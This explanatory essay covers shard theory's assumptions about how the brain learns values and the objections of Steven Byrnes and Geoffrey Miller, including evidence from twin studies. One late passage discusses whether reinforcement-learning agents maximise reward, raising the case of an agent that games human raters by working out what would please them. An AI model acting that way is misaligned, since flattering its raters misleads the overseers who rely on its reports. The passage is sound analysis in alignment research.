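# Shard theory's assumptions about the brain and the critics who question them

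## The three assumptions and the account of values built on them

Shard theory is an account of how human values form. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed it in 2022. They wrote for people working on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals fit what people want. Their main claim is that people learn their values over a lifetime, rather than having them written into the brain by genes. Genes supply a learning system and some simple circuits that release reward, and values grow out of whatever that reward strengthens. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example. When a friend smiles, a person's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to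 meet the friend or tell a joke, for similar occasions. Repetition builds a lasting influence on decisions, which Pope and Turner call a shard.

Pope and Turner think the process that produces human values is much simpler than the values themselves, which they grant look like a heap of evolutionary hacks. Their theory competes with the familiar view that evolution gave the mind many specialised drives, perhaps one for status and another for family.

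In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope gave two reasons for studying people in order to align machines. The first is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values needs some idea of what they are and how they arise. The second, bolder reason is that the best way to reproduce something poorly understood is to repeat the process that produced it. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the visible surface more exactly than a human copyist can, but a copyist working in paint also reproduces the texture and smell, which may turn out to matter. Human values probably have aspects that nobody has thought to write down, and copying the process might capture them too. All this assumes that human learning resembles the training of artificial neural networks closely enough for engineers to copy it. Pope thinks it does, so the argument depends heavily on three claims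 about the brain.

### Three assumptions about the brain

In the online essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) first assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is "basically (locally) randomly initialized". The phrase comes from machine learning, where engineers choose a neural network's overall layout, fill in its connection strengths with random numbers and leave the rest to training. Because the randomness is local, the assumption allows genes to fix the brain's large-scale wiring, such as which regions connect to which, but not most of the fine connections inside a region.

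The idea comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who estimated in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022) that more than 90 per cent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. Byrnes means that this part of the brain is useless to the organism at first, sending out helpful signals no more often than chance would. Pope later stated the assumption less starkly, telling AXRP that genes do give the cortex some structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. Genes directly specify such things as the heartbeat, flinching from pain and the tendency of the eyes to follow faces.

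Charles Foster, who wrote the series' appendix on evidence, points to the slowness of human development. If genes had already built useful behaviour into the cortex, babies should not need years to fend for themselves. This is weak evidence, because genetically programmed changes can also take years to appear, as puberty does. Vision, language and other functions occupy roughly the same places in most people's brains, which seems hard to square with a cortex that starts out random. Turner guesses that fixed entry points such as the optic nerve, together with the energy needed to send signals over long distances, push every brain towards a similar layout. Edge detectors would then develop in the primary visual cortex because they are useful to everyone and keeping them near the incoming signal saves energy.

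Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts itself to predict better. The predictions range from whether a cell in the visual cortex is about to register an edge to whether the person coming down the street is a friend. The brain needs no teacher, because what happens next supplies the correct answer. Pope and Turner believe that this process builds the world model, the learned representation of things, people and what follows from actions.

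Foster's evidence here is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule neuroscientists have observed at synapses, the junctions between neurons. When one neuron fires shortly before another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger, so the earlier signal comes to foreshadow the later one. Single synapses can therefore do something like prediction, but the rule alone does not show how the brain builds something as complex as a model of a room and the people in it.

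The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Hard-wired circuits in the brainstem and midbrain release reward under certain conditions, and reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances. Credit assignment is the process that determines which recent thoughts are strengthened. Pope and Turner take no position on the exact algorithm, but they suspect that the inborn one is crude and that people gradually learn better ones.

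Foster cites dopamine in support. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward exceeds expectation and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. This matches the reward prediction error in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which is the reward just received plus the further reward now expected, minus the total expected a moment earlier. The match is good evidence that the brain learns from reward, but it doesn't show what the brain treats as rewarding, which must be something simple for shard theory to hold.

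Pope thinks that prediction and reward account for most, but not all, of what a person learns. An infant's bias towards looking at faces, the distances between brain regions and the amount of noise in neurons also affect what is learned. Pope treats these as influences on the two learning processes.

### How a baby comes to value juice

In shard theory, a value is any contextual influence on decision-making. This includes a fondness for doughnuts as well as love of one's family, and philosophers would call many such values desires. "Context" means the inputs that reach a brain circuit at a given moment, including thoughts and bodily states as well as the surroundings. A shard is a set of these influences that similar past rewards have built up, and it is most active in situations like those in which it formed. Pope and Turner say that most shards pursue goals at about the level of a bacterium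 or a thermostat, and are not little people inside the head, each with its own view of the world.

Shard theory's worked example is a baby who learns to like apple juice. The example is presented as speculation about the mechanism, and its details matter less than the order of events.

Suppose genes wire up a circuit that takes two inputs, the state of the taste buds and the body's need for food, and releases reward when a hungry baby has sugar on its tongue. This is the simplest form of the innate reward function that the reinforcement learning assumption requires. The circuit contains no information about juice, pouches or drinking. If the cortex starts out locally random, the rest of the newborn brain contains none either, so the first sip is more or less an accident.

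When sugar reaches the baby's tongue, reward follows, and credit assignment strengthens what the baby was just doing. After some repetitions, the baby reflexively moves an arm towards a pouch that appears in the middle of its visual field. David Udell, a member of the same research group, uses a lollipop as the example in his overview, also titled *Shard Theory* (Udell 2022). He suggests that the inborn credit assignment could be as crude as strengthening every computation active in the last 30 seconds, except those already running just before then. Such a rule would also strengthen random twitches, but twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so later experience would not keep strengthening them.

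At this stage the baby can respond only to juice in plain view. Through self-supervised learning, it learns to predict what comes next and so builds a rough world model, which eventually represents a juice pouch that is within reach but behind the baby's back. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. Reward now strengthens both the turn and the grab, specifically for occasions when the world model places juice behind the baby, so the habit comes to depend on a learned concept instead of a patch of colour.

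The brain needs little more than this to start planning. In learning to predict its sensations, it has already learned what its own movements lead to. If the baby tends to make whichever movement it predicts will bring the pouch into view, that tendency will earn reward and grow. The reward circuits respond to many things, so other shards grow at the same time, and different shards can favour conflicting actions. A hungry baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets nothing to drink, and Pope and Turner expect reinforcement learning to weed out this dithering. The result is a crude planner whose choices reflect the combined influence of several shards. Pope and Turner call that influence "bidding". The juice shard bids for plans that, according to the world model, end in drinking juice.

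Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to pursue juice for itself, and not merely as a means to reward, because credit assignment strengthens the computations that produced the successful sip. Those computations involved the concept of a juice pouch. None had the form "do whatever sets off the sugar circuit", so nothing of that form was strengthened. An adult with a juice shard may understand that a wire in the brain could set off the sugar circuit directly. But the adult's world model also predicts that using the wire would lead to less juice-drinking, so the juice shard bids against it. Pope and Turner think this is one reason why most people don't want to stimulate their own reward centres, and why many want to protect the values they already have.

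This part of the account requires the baby to form concepts of objects, and habits that use them, before it forms any useful concept of its own reward. Pope and Turner conjecture that development happens in this order. They also accept that some shards form around rewarding experience itself, which would explain why people value pleasure for its own sake too.

Pope and Turner then extend the account to altruism, using the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning nearby. Most people would ruin their shoes to save the child, yet few donate the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suppose that one inborn circuit rewards the sight of a smile and that another draws attention to large eyes. Rewards for helping children would then come mostly in person, so the resulting shard would be most active when the child is present. The explanation fits the behavior, but it came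 after the fact, and the smile circuit is a supposition. To show that the theory rules something out, they invent the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and reject it because no history of reward would connect the two. That constraint is loose, because a determined theorist can imagine a suitable history for a great many habits.

### Why genes may be unable to reach learned concepts

In another essay of the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner draws a further conclusion from the random start, one that puts shard theory in sharper conflict with evolutionary psychology than the juice story does. Turner begins with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, and the engineer would like to write a program in advance that inspects the AI's internal state and counts the trees the AI believes exist. But before training, the engineer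 doesn't know which parts of the network will encode the concept, or in what form, and so can't tell the program where to look. Turner calls such information inaccessible.

The same obstacle applies to the human brain. Genes cannot specify in advance where to connect a circuit that produces fear when a person thinks about death, though such a circuit would be part of a tidy evolutionary explanation of the fear of death. The concept of death forms during life, in a cortex whose fine wiring is not set by genes, and even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, another person's status, cheating on a partner or a sunk cost (money or effort already spent), and infers that these have no hard-wired detectors either.

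The claim is only about direct specification. Genes still help to shape the whole adult brain, including its concepts, much as a programmer who writes the training code helps to shape the finished network. Turner also allows that genes can hard-wire detectors for raw sensory signals. The cells that carry information out of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could specify a detector for cute faces that connects to those cells and triggers reward. The sugar circuit in the juice example is another such detector.

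Turner sets out the logic as a choice among three possibilities, at least one of which must hold:

- Inaccessibility is a problem that AI engineers could overcome, and the genome has overcome it.
- The genome has solved the problem in some way that engineers cannot copy for AI.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events.

Turner argues that the genome never found a solution. He thinks this would be enormous news for alignment, because it would mean that people come to care about one another without one, and an AI might too. He thinks a solution that engineers could copy would also be enormous news, because it would show them how to tie an AI's motives to its concepts.

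A circuit could find the concept of a person at a fixed position relative to other concepts if every brain learned edges first, then shapes, then people, and arranged them in much the same way. Turner answers this possibility with the case of people born blind. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss the concept. If that circuit were an important source of concern for others, people born blind should lack some of that concern. Turner assumes that they do not, and concludes that there is probably no such circuit.

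The argument counts against only a detector that works by location and relies on the layout of a sighted brain. Another detector tied to voices or touch could serve blind people just as well. Turner concedes that evolution might have found some other design, and has revised the odds several times. The original figure was under 4 per cent. It rose to about 8 per cent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, when it became an estimate that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and fell to 3 per cent in August 2022. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a technique that steers what a neural network learns into chosen parts of it. If engineers can decide roughly where a network will store something before they train it, genes might do something similar in the cortex. Turner does not claim to know that they do, but the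 30 per cent estimate makes the argument much less secure than it looked in 2022.

Turner also remarks that values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex does not learn from scratch. Learning from scratch is sufficient for inaccessibility, because if no content is inborn, the genome cannot specify where that content will be stored. But a cortex with much inborn structure could still store its learned concepts in unpredictable places. Evidence against a locally random cortex would therefore weaken the argument without refuting it.

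By 2023 Pope was describing how genes could influence learned concepts without having to locate them in advance. Genes can specify a predictor for a signal at a known location, such as salt on the tongue. Over a lifetime the predictor learns which parts of the world model go with salt, becoming what Pope calls a learned pointer. When the body runs short of salt, hard-wired circuitry can use the pointer to make those parts attractive, which is how Pope, following Byrnes, explains the behaviour of salt-starved rats. Pope told AXRP that shard theory is not a blank-slate view, and that the default guess for any behavioural trait should be half genetic and half environmental influence. People whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar, for instance, will tend to develop a liking for sweets. The inaccessibility argument concerns how genes exert their influence and implies nothing about how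 much they have.

### What the authors cannot yet explain

Pope and Turner give embarrassment as an example of a gap in their account. Someone sends a drunken text message, feels embarrassed later, and seems to undergo a penalty that makes a repeat less likely. Genes cannot contain a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner admit that they do not really understand how the penalty arises. Romantic jealousy poses the same difficulty. When a reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce it, the reply in the online discussion was "I don't know", followed by a guess that people first get the idea of reacting this way from culture and imitation, and that unpleasant experiences of ending up alone then strengthen the reaction.

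Pope and Turner also deliberately left out learned reinforcers, which are things that become rewarding because they regularly come before a reward, such as a sound that a dog always hears before a treat. They also postponed the values that people absorb from their culture or by imitating others, and the changes of mind that moral reflection can bring about without any outside reward. These are large omissions for a theory of human values, since many of the values people would list plausibly come to them in these ways.

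Some known behaviour fits the theory only loosely. People tend to take 500 dollars today over 505 tomorrow, yet prefer 505 dollars in 366 days to 500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant gains activate different shards, but have no satisfying explanation for why they should. They also came across an experiment on pigeons whose results seem to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon a course of action after investing in it. Udell is most puzzled that people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes. The primitive reward circuits have no access to this improved understanding, so it is hard to see why credit assignment should improve, as Pope and Turner assume it does. Udell thinks that confusions of this sort might well falsify the theory.

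Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions. The reply was that the theory is best falsified through its assumptions. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the reasoning would fail. If evolution had furnished the mind with specialised modules, shards would probably not be the main explanation of people's values. Experiments on the theory as a whole are harder to devise, because each person's shards depend on their history of reward, and different histories can produce very different values. Shard theory therefore rules out few values or actions, and explaining any one of them gives it little support. The assumptions about the brain are easier to test, especially the claim that the cortex begins without useful content.

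## Where Steven Byrnes agrees and disagrees with shard theory

Steven Byrnes agrees with shard theory about learning from scratch. The theory took its assumption of a locally random cortex from his work, and he still holds it with confidence. In 2022 Turner wrote that the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes's picture of the brain, some of it through private exchanges that spring, and that he knew of no neuroscience on which the two disagreed. One reader called shard theory mostly an attractive new name for Byrnes's ideas. Turner answered that it has different emphases, such as how shards bargain with one another and where biases come from, and that he also expects it to apply to AI systems. Byrnes suspected "a game of telephone" in which some of his meaning had been lost. His main objections concern reward, which plays a large part in his own model of the brain.

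### A brain in two parts

Byrnes calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem. In the January 2026 revision of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, it consists of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, all broadly defined. The cortex includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The striatum is a group of structures beneath the cortex. The amygdala, which is involved in emotional reactions, belongs partly to the cortex and partly to the striatum. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. Byrnes originally put the Learning Subsystem's share at 96 per cent. In July 2024 he removed two regions, the thalamus and the pallidum, and lowered the figure to "more than 90 per cent".

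The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which is active and useful from birth. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes compares its contents to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that implements specific practical rules, such as which forms to attach to a Californian tax return. One such rule in the brain might be to respond to a shortage of food by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, reducing fertility and growth, and dulling pain. The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem by sending it rewards and corrections. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. In a simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards high social status.

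A cortex that learns from scratch can still have structure at birth. Byrnes illustrates this with convolutional networks, which engineers often use to recognise images. The engineer decides in advance which layer feeds which, and has the network apply the same small filters all over the picture. This gives the network a strong tendency to find patterns among neighbouring pixels, wherever they appear. But the filters start out as random numbers, so the network recognises nothing until someone trains it. Byrnes thinks genes give the cortex a similar start, along with learning rules and learning speeds that can differ between regions and change with age.

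A reader who knew neuroscience thought the example of convolutional networks counted against Byrnes, since engineers adopted them because networks with less built-in structure were poor at classifying images. Byrnes replied that the engineers had only replaced one learning-from-scratch algorithm with another. His definition is so broad that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would satisfy it. To refute him, a critic would therefore have to find inborn structure that does something useful before any learning happens, and Byrnes allows that some learning may happen in the womb.

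The definition also allows for behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a brainstem circuit that can recognise a good song but with no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, but its genes would determine which song it learned, because they built the circuit that rewards it.

Byrnes's most specific argument for a random start concerns granule cells, tiny neurons of which the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion. Neuroscientists think these cells mix incoming signals in many combinations, and later neurons pick out the useful ones. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify every connection. If the mixing is random, later neurons have to learn how to use it. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells, but Byrnes is not sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.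 The reader who had raised the convolutional networks doubted that the argument extends to the cortex, where the connections leading out of the main input layer are selective. Byrnes relies more on experience. For years he has tried to explain facts of psychology by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, and he keeps finding explanations he likes. That gives him a reason to continue, but it is weak evidence for anyone else because he judges the explanations himself.

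### How hard-wired circuits respond to learned thoughts

Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. Visual signals go to the visual cortex, which learns from scratch, and also to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is diving at it, and the mouse's brainstem contains a circuit that detects such shapes and triggers running away. According to the inaccessibility argument, genes could not have built this reflex from the visual cortex.

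But people also react to dangers that no brainstem detector could pick up, such as a spider they have only been told is behind them. Byrnes explains this with thought assessors, learned predictors that turn the current thought into a signal the Steering Subsystem can use. He places most of them in the striatum and amygdala, and in later work usually calls them short-term predictors. His essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) uses spiders to show how they work.

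Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. A brainstem circuit responds to the skittering movement. The circuit is a rough detector, so a centipede would also set it off and a motionless spider might not. It produces physiological arousal and turns the eyes and head towards the movement. It also forces attention onto what the eyes see, so thoughts about the spider replace the daydream.

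Meanwhile, a thought assessor receives signals from the cortex and uses them to predict the level of arousal. The Steering Subsystem supplies the actual level, and the error (actual minus predicted) adjusts the assessor's connections. After some repetition, the patterns of cortical activity that go with spiders produce a prediction of high arousal. In Byrnes's account, the assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. Without that restriction and the forced shift of attention, it might associate the fright with Taylor Swift.

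Later, a friend says that there is a spider behind the person's chair. The brainstem detector has nothing to respond to, but the words activate the learned concept of a spider, and the assessor predicts arousal. The Steering Subsystem can accept this prediction and produce the arousal. The genes only had to supply the detector, an assessor with access to many cortical signals, and the connections between the two, not the location of the spider concept in the cortex.

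This is essentially the mechanism that Pope, following Byrnes, described in 2023 as a learned pointer. Both sides therefore accept that inborn circuits can respond indirectly to learned concepts. They disagree more about what those circuits are like, and about how much a theory of values can explain before anyone has worked that out.

### Byrnes's objections

Pope and Turner call the inborn reward circuitry "crude". Byrnes would not have chosen that word, because he thinks the circuitry is intricate. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program written partly in ordinary language), while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. He bases this on humans having only about 25,000 genes but some 100 trillion synapses. He therefore agrees with Pope and Turner's main point, that the inborn part is much simpler than what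 grows from it. But thousands of lines could still specify many separate drives. His list includes disgust, awe, fear of heights, a taste for certain landscapes and a range of social instincts. Some drives change with age without any learning, as the sex drive does at puberty.

Nobody has written the pseudocode, so the figures are rough guesses. The gap may also be smaller than "crude" suggests. When another reader took shard theory to mean a general learning algorithm plus "a bunch of evolutionary nudges", one of its authors said this was correct. The difference still matters to anyone who hopes to give an AI human values by repeating the process that produced them, because that process would include several thousand lines of unknown code.

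Byrnes has also complained repeatedly about the word "values", which he thinks should be "desires". He gives the example of a person who likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. There are not 5,000 genes for these 5,000 likings. Some genes affect taste and others the sense of beauty, and experience also shapes what the person likes. A first kiss beside the Charles, for example, would probably make them a little fonder of the river. The claim that genes do not list what people want is hardly controversial when applied to likings such as these. It sounds much bolder when readers take "values" to mean moral principles or lasting traits of character, and some of the hostility to shard theory probably comes from that reading. When another reader raised the same point, one of the theory's authors replied that a person who calls something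 good but never acts to promote it does not value it in the sense that matters for alignment. This explains the choice of word but leaves open whether moral principles form in the same way as a liking for chocolate.

Byrnes mostly agrees with Pope and Turner on the inaccessibility argument, though he said he was not sure he would have put it as they did. He grants that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, and doubts only that genes could pick out the individual neurons. He does not think that humans have an inborn fear of death, but he says that genes could still produce one indirectly, with the help of learning. His version therefore rules out genes wiring a fear directly to the neurons for a learned concept, but not genes leading people to have that fear. Readers can easily take Turner's broader conclusion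 to mean that genes have little influence on what people think and want.

When a reader suggested that people become cooperative because they live among others who reward and punish them, Byrnes disagreed. He replied that high-functioning sociopaths live in the same society and do not become cooperative, so the innate reward function must play a large part. He reports that a couple of sociopaths he has known well could say correctly what honour or justice required, but were not moved by it. He added that he did not know whether inborn reward would be enough without the right social surroundings. His evidence is anecdotal, and people who share a society can have very different childhoods. Sociopaths might also differ in how their brains learn rather than in what their brains find rewarding. Even taken at face value, the example counts against explaining morality by social feedback alone, which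 shard theory doesn't do. It does suggest that the details of the reward circuits matter a great deal.

His most serious objection is that shard theory does not specify the rewards. In the same discussion, one of its authors proposed working out how to give AI systems good "reinforcement events", meaning rewards that strengthen the right thoughts, and expected this to work fairly well. Byrnes said he would withhold judgment until somebody stated exactly what those rewards were. He was open to the weaker claim that there are some obvious things to try, which nobody has strong reason to think will succeed or fail. One of the theory's authors had argued elsewhere in the discussion that humans are the only known source of human values, and that if they got those values by learning from reward, critics should be slower to dismiss methods that train AI in a similar way. That argument shows, at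 most, that some reward function can produce human values, but an engineer would need to know which one. Byrnes expects AI developers to leave out the human social drives by default, since an AI can be highly capable without them and nobody yet knows how the brain produces them.

Lastly, Turner argued in a separate essay that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not try to maximise reward. Byrnes would say that it "won't necessarily" do so, and would restrict the claim to agents that, like people, learn a model of the world and use it to plan. If such an agent's first few rewards all arrive when it completes a task, it may come to want the completed task, the reward, or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants to complete tasks, and can foresee situations that would bring reward without completion, may avoid those situations, just as people avoid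 addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicts. It then never has the experiences that would change its goal.

Others in the discussion objected that this works only if reward and task completion coincide almost perfectly. If human raters supply the reward, for instance, an agent could nearly always earn slightly more by working out what would please them. Byrnes accepted this, other things being equal, but replied that other features of training could still favour the agent that cares about the task. His cautious wording fits shard theory better than Turner's, since the theory allows some shards to form around rewarding experience.

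### A proposal for the social rewards

Byrnes has tried to supply part of the missing specification. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) aimed only to "gesture at the kinds of algorithms" that researchers should look for. The 2024 essay proposes an actual circuit for compassion and spite, addressing a problem that Byrnes says had puzzled him since 2019. An inborn circuit somehow has to react when a person hears from Jun that Xiu finds them attractive, and react differently if the admirer is Fang, but that information exists only as activity in a cortex whose contents the genes cannot label.

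The mechanism begins with brainstem detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. These switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A thought assessor learns to predict the flag, just as another learned to predict fear of spiders, so the flag also comes on when someone only thinks about an absent person.

Byrnes then supposes that the flag withdraws attention from interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, for a fraction of a second. Normally the cortex's representation of a feeling has to match signals from the body. Without that constraint, the representation settles into whatever fits the rest of the current thought. If the thought is about a colleague, Zoe, who looks tense, the cortex represents tension. A thought assessor has already learned, from the person's own bodily states,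 to turn this representation into a signal of tension. It now sends that signal because of Zoe, and since the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats it as information about her. The assessor does not learn during these moments, so other people's feelings do not distort what it has learned from the person's own.

Another assessor, which uses what the person sees, can learn that meetings with Zoe are stressful and then trigger stress when she approaches. The brain can therefore separate the person's own reaction to Zoe from what Zoe seems to feel.

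In the last step, another signal in the Steering Subsystem marks Zoe as friend or enemy. If she is a friend, her apparent pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, which produces compassion. If she is an enemy, the effects are reversed, producing spite. Arousal determines the strength of the reaction, so a boss's feelings usually matter more than a neighbour's. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked and admired. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at, so people get much of the reward when others feel pleased with them in particular.

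Byrnes's circuit gives concern for others a more direct inborn basis than the smile detector that Pope and Turner suppose. A smile detector rewards a visible cue, and the rest depends on learning. Byrnes's circuit rewards a person based on what they believe someone else feels, even when that someone is far away. Learning still determines who counts as a friend and what the person believes about the friend's feelings. The circuit can respond to what the other person feels, but not directly to what they see or think. If they are looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that fact, because no inborn signal stands for saxophones.

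The evidence for the circuit is thin. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only companions they were friendly towards. He concedes that something simpler would explain this, such as an inborn reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. His theory also suggests that people who are not easily aroused should care more about status, relative to compassion, than others do. He has not checked this, and calls it a weak prediction because many other things could affect the balance.

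Byrnes regards the two subsystems, the inborn detectors, and the thought assessors as "rock-solid", and feels fairly good about the roles of attention and learning rates. He calls the compassion circuit much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". Two follow-up essays in November 2025 connected the proposal to everyday experience, one through a reward for sympathy and the other through a reward for approval. Byrnes, now at the Astera Institute, still presents the work as "a sketch" in the preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026). He does not know where in the brain the flag is, but his first guess is a group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests that experimenters find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its signals go, and study each of those places in turn.

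## Critics who say that genes shape values more directly

Byrnes accepts that the cortex learns from scratch and mainly wants to know more about the rewards, but Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects to the learning-from-scratch assumption itself. In October 2022 he published a long critique arguing that shard theory revives the "blank slate", the view that upbringing and culture account for nearly everything in the human mind. Miller thinks the theory's inborn reward circuits do not exempt it, because every credible blank-slate theory has included some. Even the strictest behaviourists of the last century accepted that sugar is rewarding from birth. He applies the label to any theory in which as little as possible is inborn and the rest comes from experience.

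### The evidence from twins

Miller's evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which studies why people differ. Researchers often compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the identical twins' correlation on a trait and the fraternal twins' correlation. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a measure of religiousness and fraternal twins at 0.3. Heritability is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. Researchers attribute the remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation to the shared family environment, which is everything besides genes that makes children in the same household alike. They attribute the other half of the variation to experiences the twins do not share and to measurement error.

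The largest analysis Miller cites, from 2015, pooled 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 49 per cent, and the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. In another analysis, of 134 studies, the main personality traits were about 40 per cent heritable. Miller thinks personality consists partly of values, since extraverts value company and conscientious people value order. He adds that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too.

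Miller thought the effect of age on heritability was especially damaging to shard theory. If genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, he argued, heritability should fall as experience accumulates. For intelligence it rises, from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. But for personality, the analysis Miller cites found small decreases in heritability with age. Miller also pointed out that some heritable traits, such as how people vote or raise their children, cannot appear until late in development.

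Miller's last line of evidence is that brain-imaging studies find genetic influence throughout the cortex, including on the connections among 39 cortical regions and on the distribution of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. He took this to contradict the assumption of a random start. Turner and Byrnes both replied that the assumption is only about local connections, so the findings do not contradict it. Genes can determine how well insulated the fibres are without building a circuit that recognises dogs. The imaging methods also measure large bundles of fibres and cannot resolve single synapses, so they are unsuited to testing a claim about fine wiring.

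Pope was surprised by the label and guessed that the genetic share was about half, much as he later did in his 2023 interview. He added that shard theory probably rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't predict a particular level of heritability.

Miller also objected that if genes cannot produce a fear of death because they cannot scan an adult brain for the concept, then by the same reasoning they could not produce a spine or a retina, and evolution would stop. Pope replied that genes plainly influence values, but the difficulty of locating learned concepts limits how they can do it, just as the facts of chemistry limit how cells can work.

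Turner agreed that evolution has made people avoid death in many ways. He denied only that genes specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. To illustrate how evolution might be limited in this way, he imagined a frog that learns to recognise a dangerous undercurrent with no fixed look or feel. Selection might never give frogs an inborn fear of it, and biologists would see the frog's many successful adaptations but miss the one that never evolved. The example answers Miller's point that animals reliably evolve responses to predators, mates and kin, because a list of successes doesn't show what evolution failed to do. It also shows how hard Turner's claim is to test by watching behaviour.

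### How learning from reward could make values heritable

Byrnes goes further than Pope. He finds twin studies compelling and thinks that learning from reward predicts their results. People differ genetically in their innate reward functions. Over the years, each person tries different ways of living and settles into those their reward function favours. People with similar reward functions therefore tend to end up alike, even if they grew up in different homes.

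This would also explain why heritability can rise with age. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose reward function disposes her to like authoritarian ideas but who isn't an authoritarian as a child because her sheltered upbringing has kept her from encountering any. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has probably come across these ideas and found that they appeal to her. The genetic difference was there from the start, but it affected her views only after she encountered the ideas.

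In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL stands for reinforcement learning), Byrnes tries to explain why heritability and learning from reward seem to conflict. People associate learning from reward with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, and so with the belief that parents can mould a child. That belief follows from learning from reward only with two further assumptions, and Byrnes doubts both.

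Byrnes argues that childhood habits don't generally last for life, because adults keep learning. He accepts that regional accents and some phobias are exceptions. But American adults changed their minds about gay marriage within a few decades, and many people behave quite differently with friends than with their families. New jobs, towns and partners also give people chances to discover what suits them. A reader objected that the range of possible lives is so large that someone who starts in one part of it may die before reaching a better one. Early experience could then have a lasting effect even on a person who never stops learning.

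The other doubtful assumption is that parents control the reward. If a child enjoys defiant thoughts, every such thought is immediately rewarding, perhaps 3,000 times a day, while parents can offer praise only a few times a day. Parents also cannot see what the child is thinking, so they may praise a child who has just misbehaved unobserved, and the child may not like being praised. According to Byrnes, the child learns whatever feels best in the parents' presence, which may not be what the parents want.

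Engineers can choose an AI's reward function, whereas parents can't choose a child's. Byrnes guessed that this part of the discussion had given Miller the impression of a blank slate. A proposal to instil values in a machine by rewarding the right thoughts sounds like a claim that parents can do the same with a child.

Byrnes's reply shows that values can be heritable even if the cortex learns from scratch, but it is weaker evidence that values actually form this way. He cites heritability studies as a main reason for believing that learning continues in adulthood, so those studies are not an independent test of that belief. He also cannot yet describe a reward function that would make defiance enjoyable or authoritarian arguments attractive.

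### Why heritability does not reveal the mechanism

Heritability is the ratio *h*² = *V*<sub>G</sub> / *V*<sub>P</sub>, where *V*<sub>P</sub> is the total variation of a trait in a population and *V*<sub>G</sub> is the part associated with genetic differences. Its value therefore depends on the population, and it can be low for traits that genes produce very reliably. The heritability of the number of feet, for example, is close to zero, because nearly everyone is born with two and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness. The heritability of height, by contrast, goes up when a country makes sure that all its children eat properly, because differences in diet shrink while the genes stay the same.

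A high heritability estimate also doesn't show how genes have their effect. Playing basketball is probably heritable, largely because height is. Someone born small and weak has better reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn from experience to be more anxious than a larger sibling. Turner gives the example of mathematical skill, which seems to be heritable even though there was little selection pressure to evolve a circuit for it. He suggests that genes affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect, and that these regions later come to handle mathematics. He expects similar explanations for the heritability of biases.

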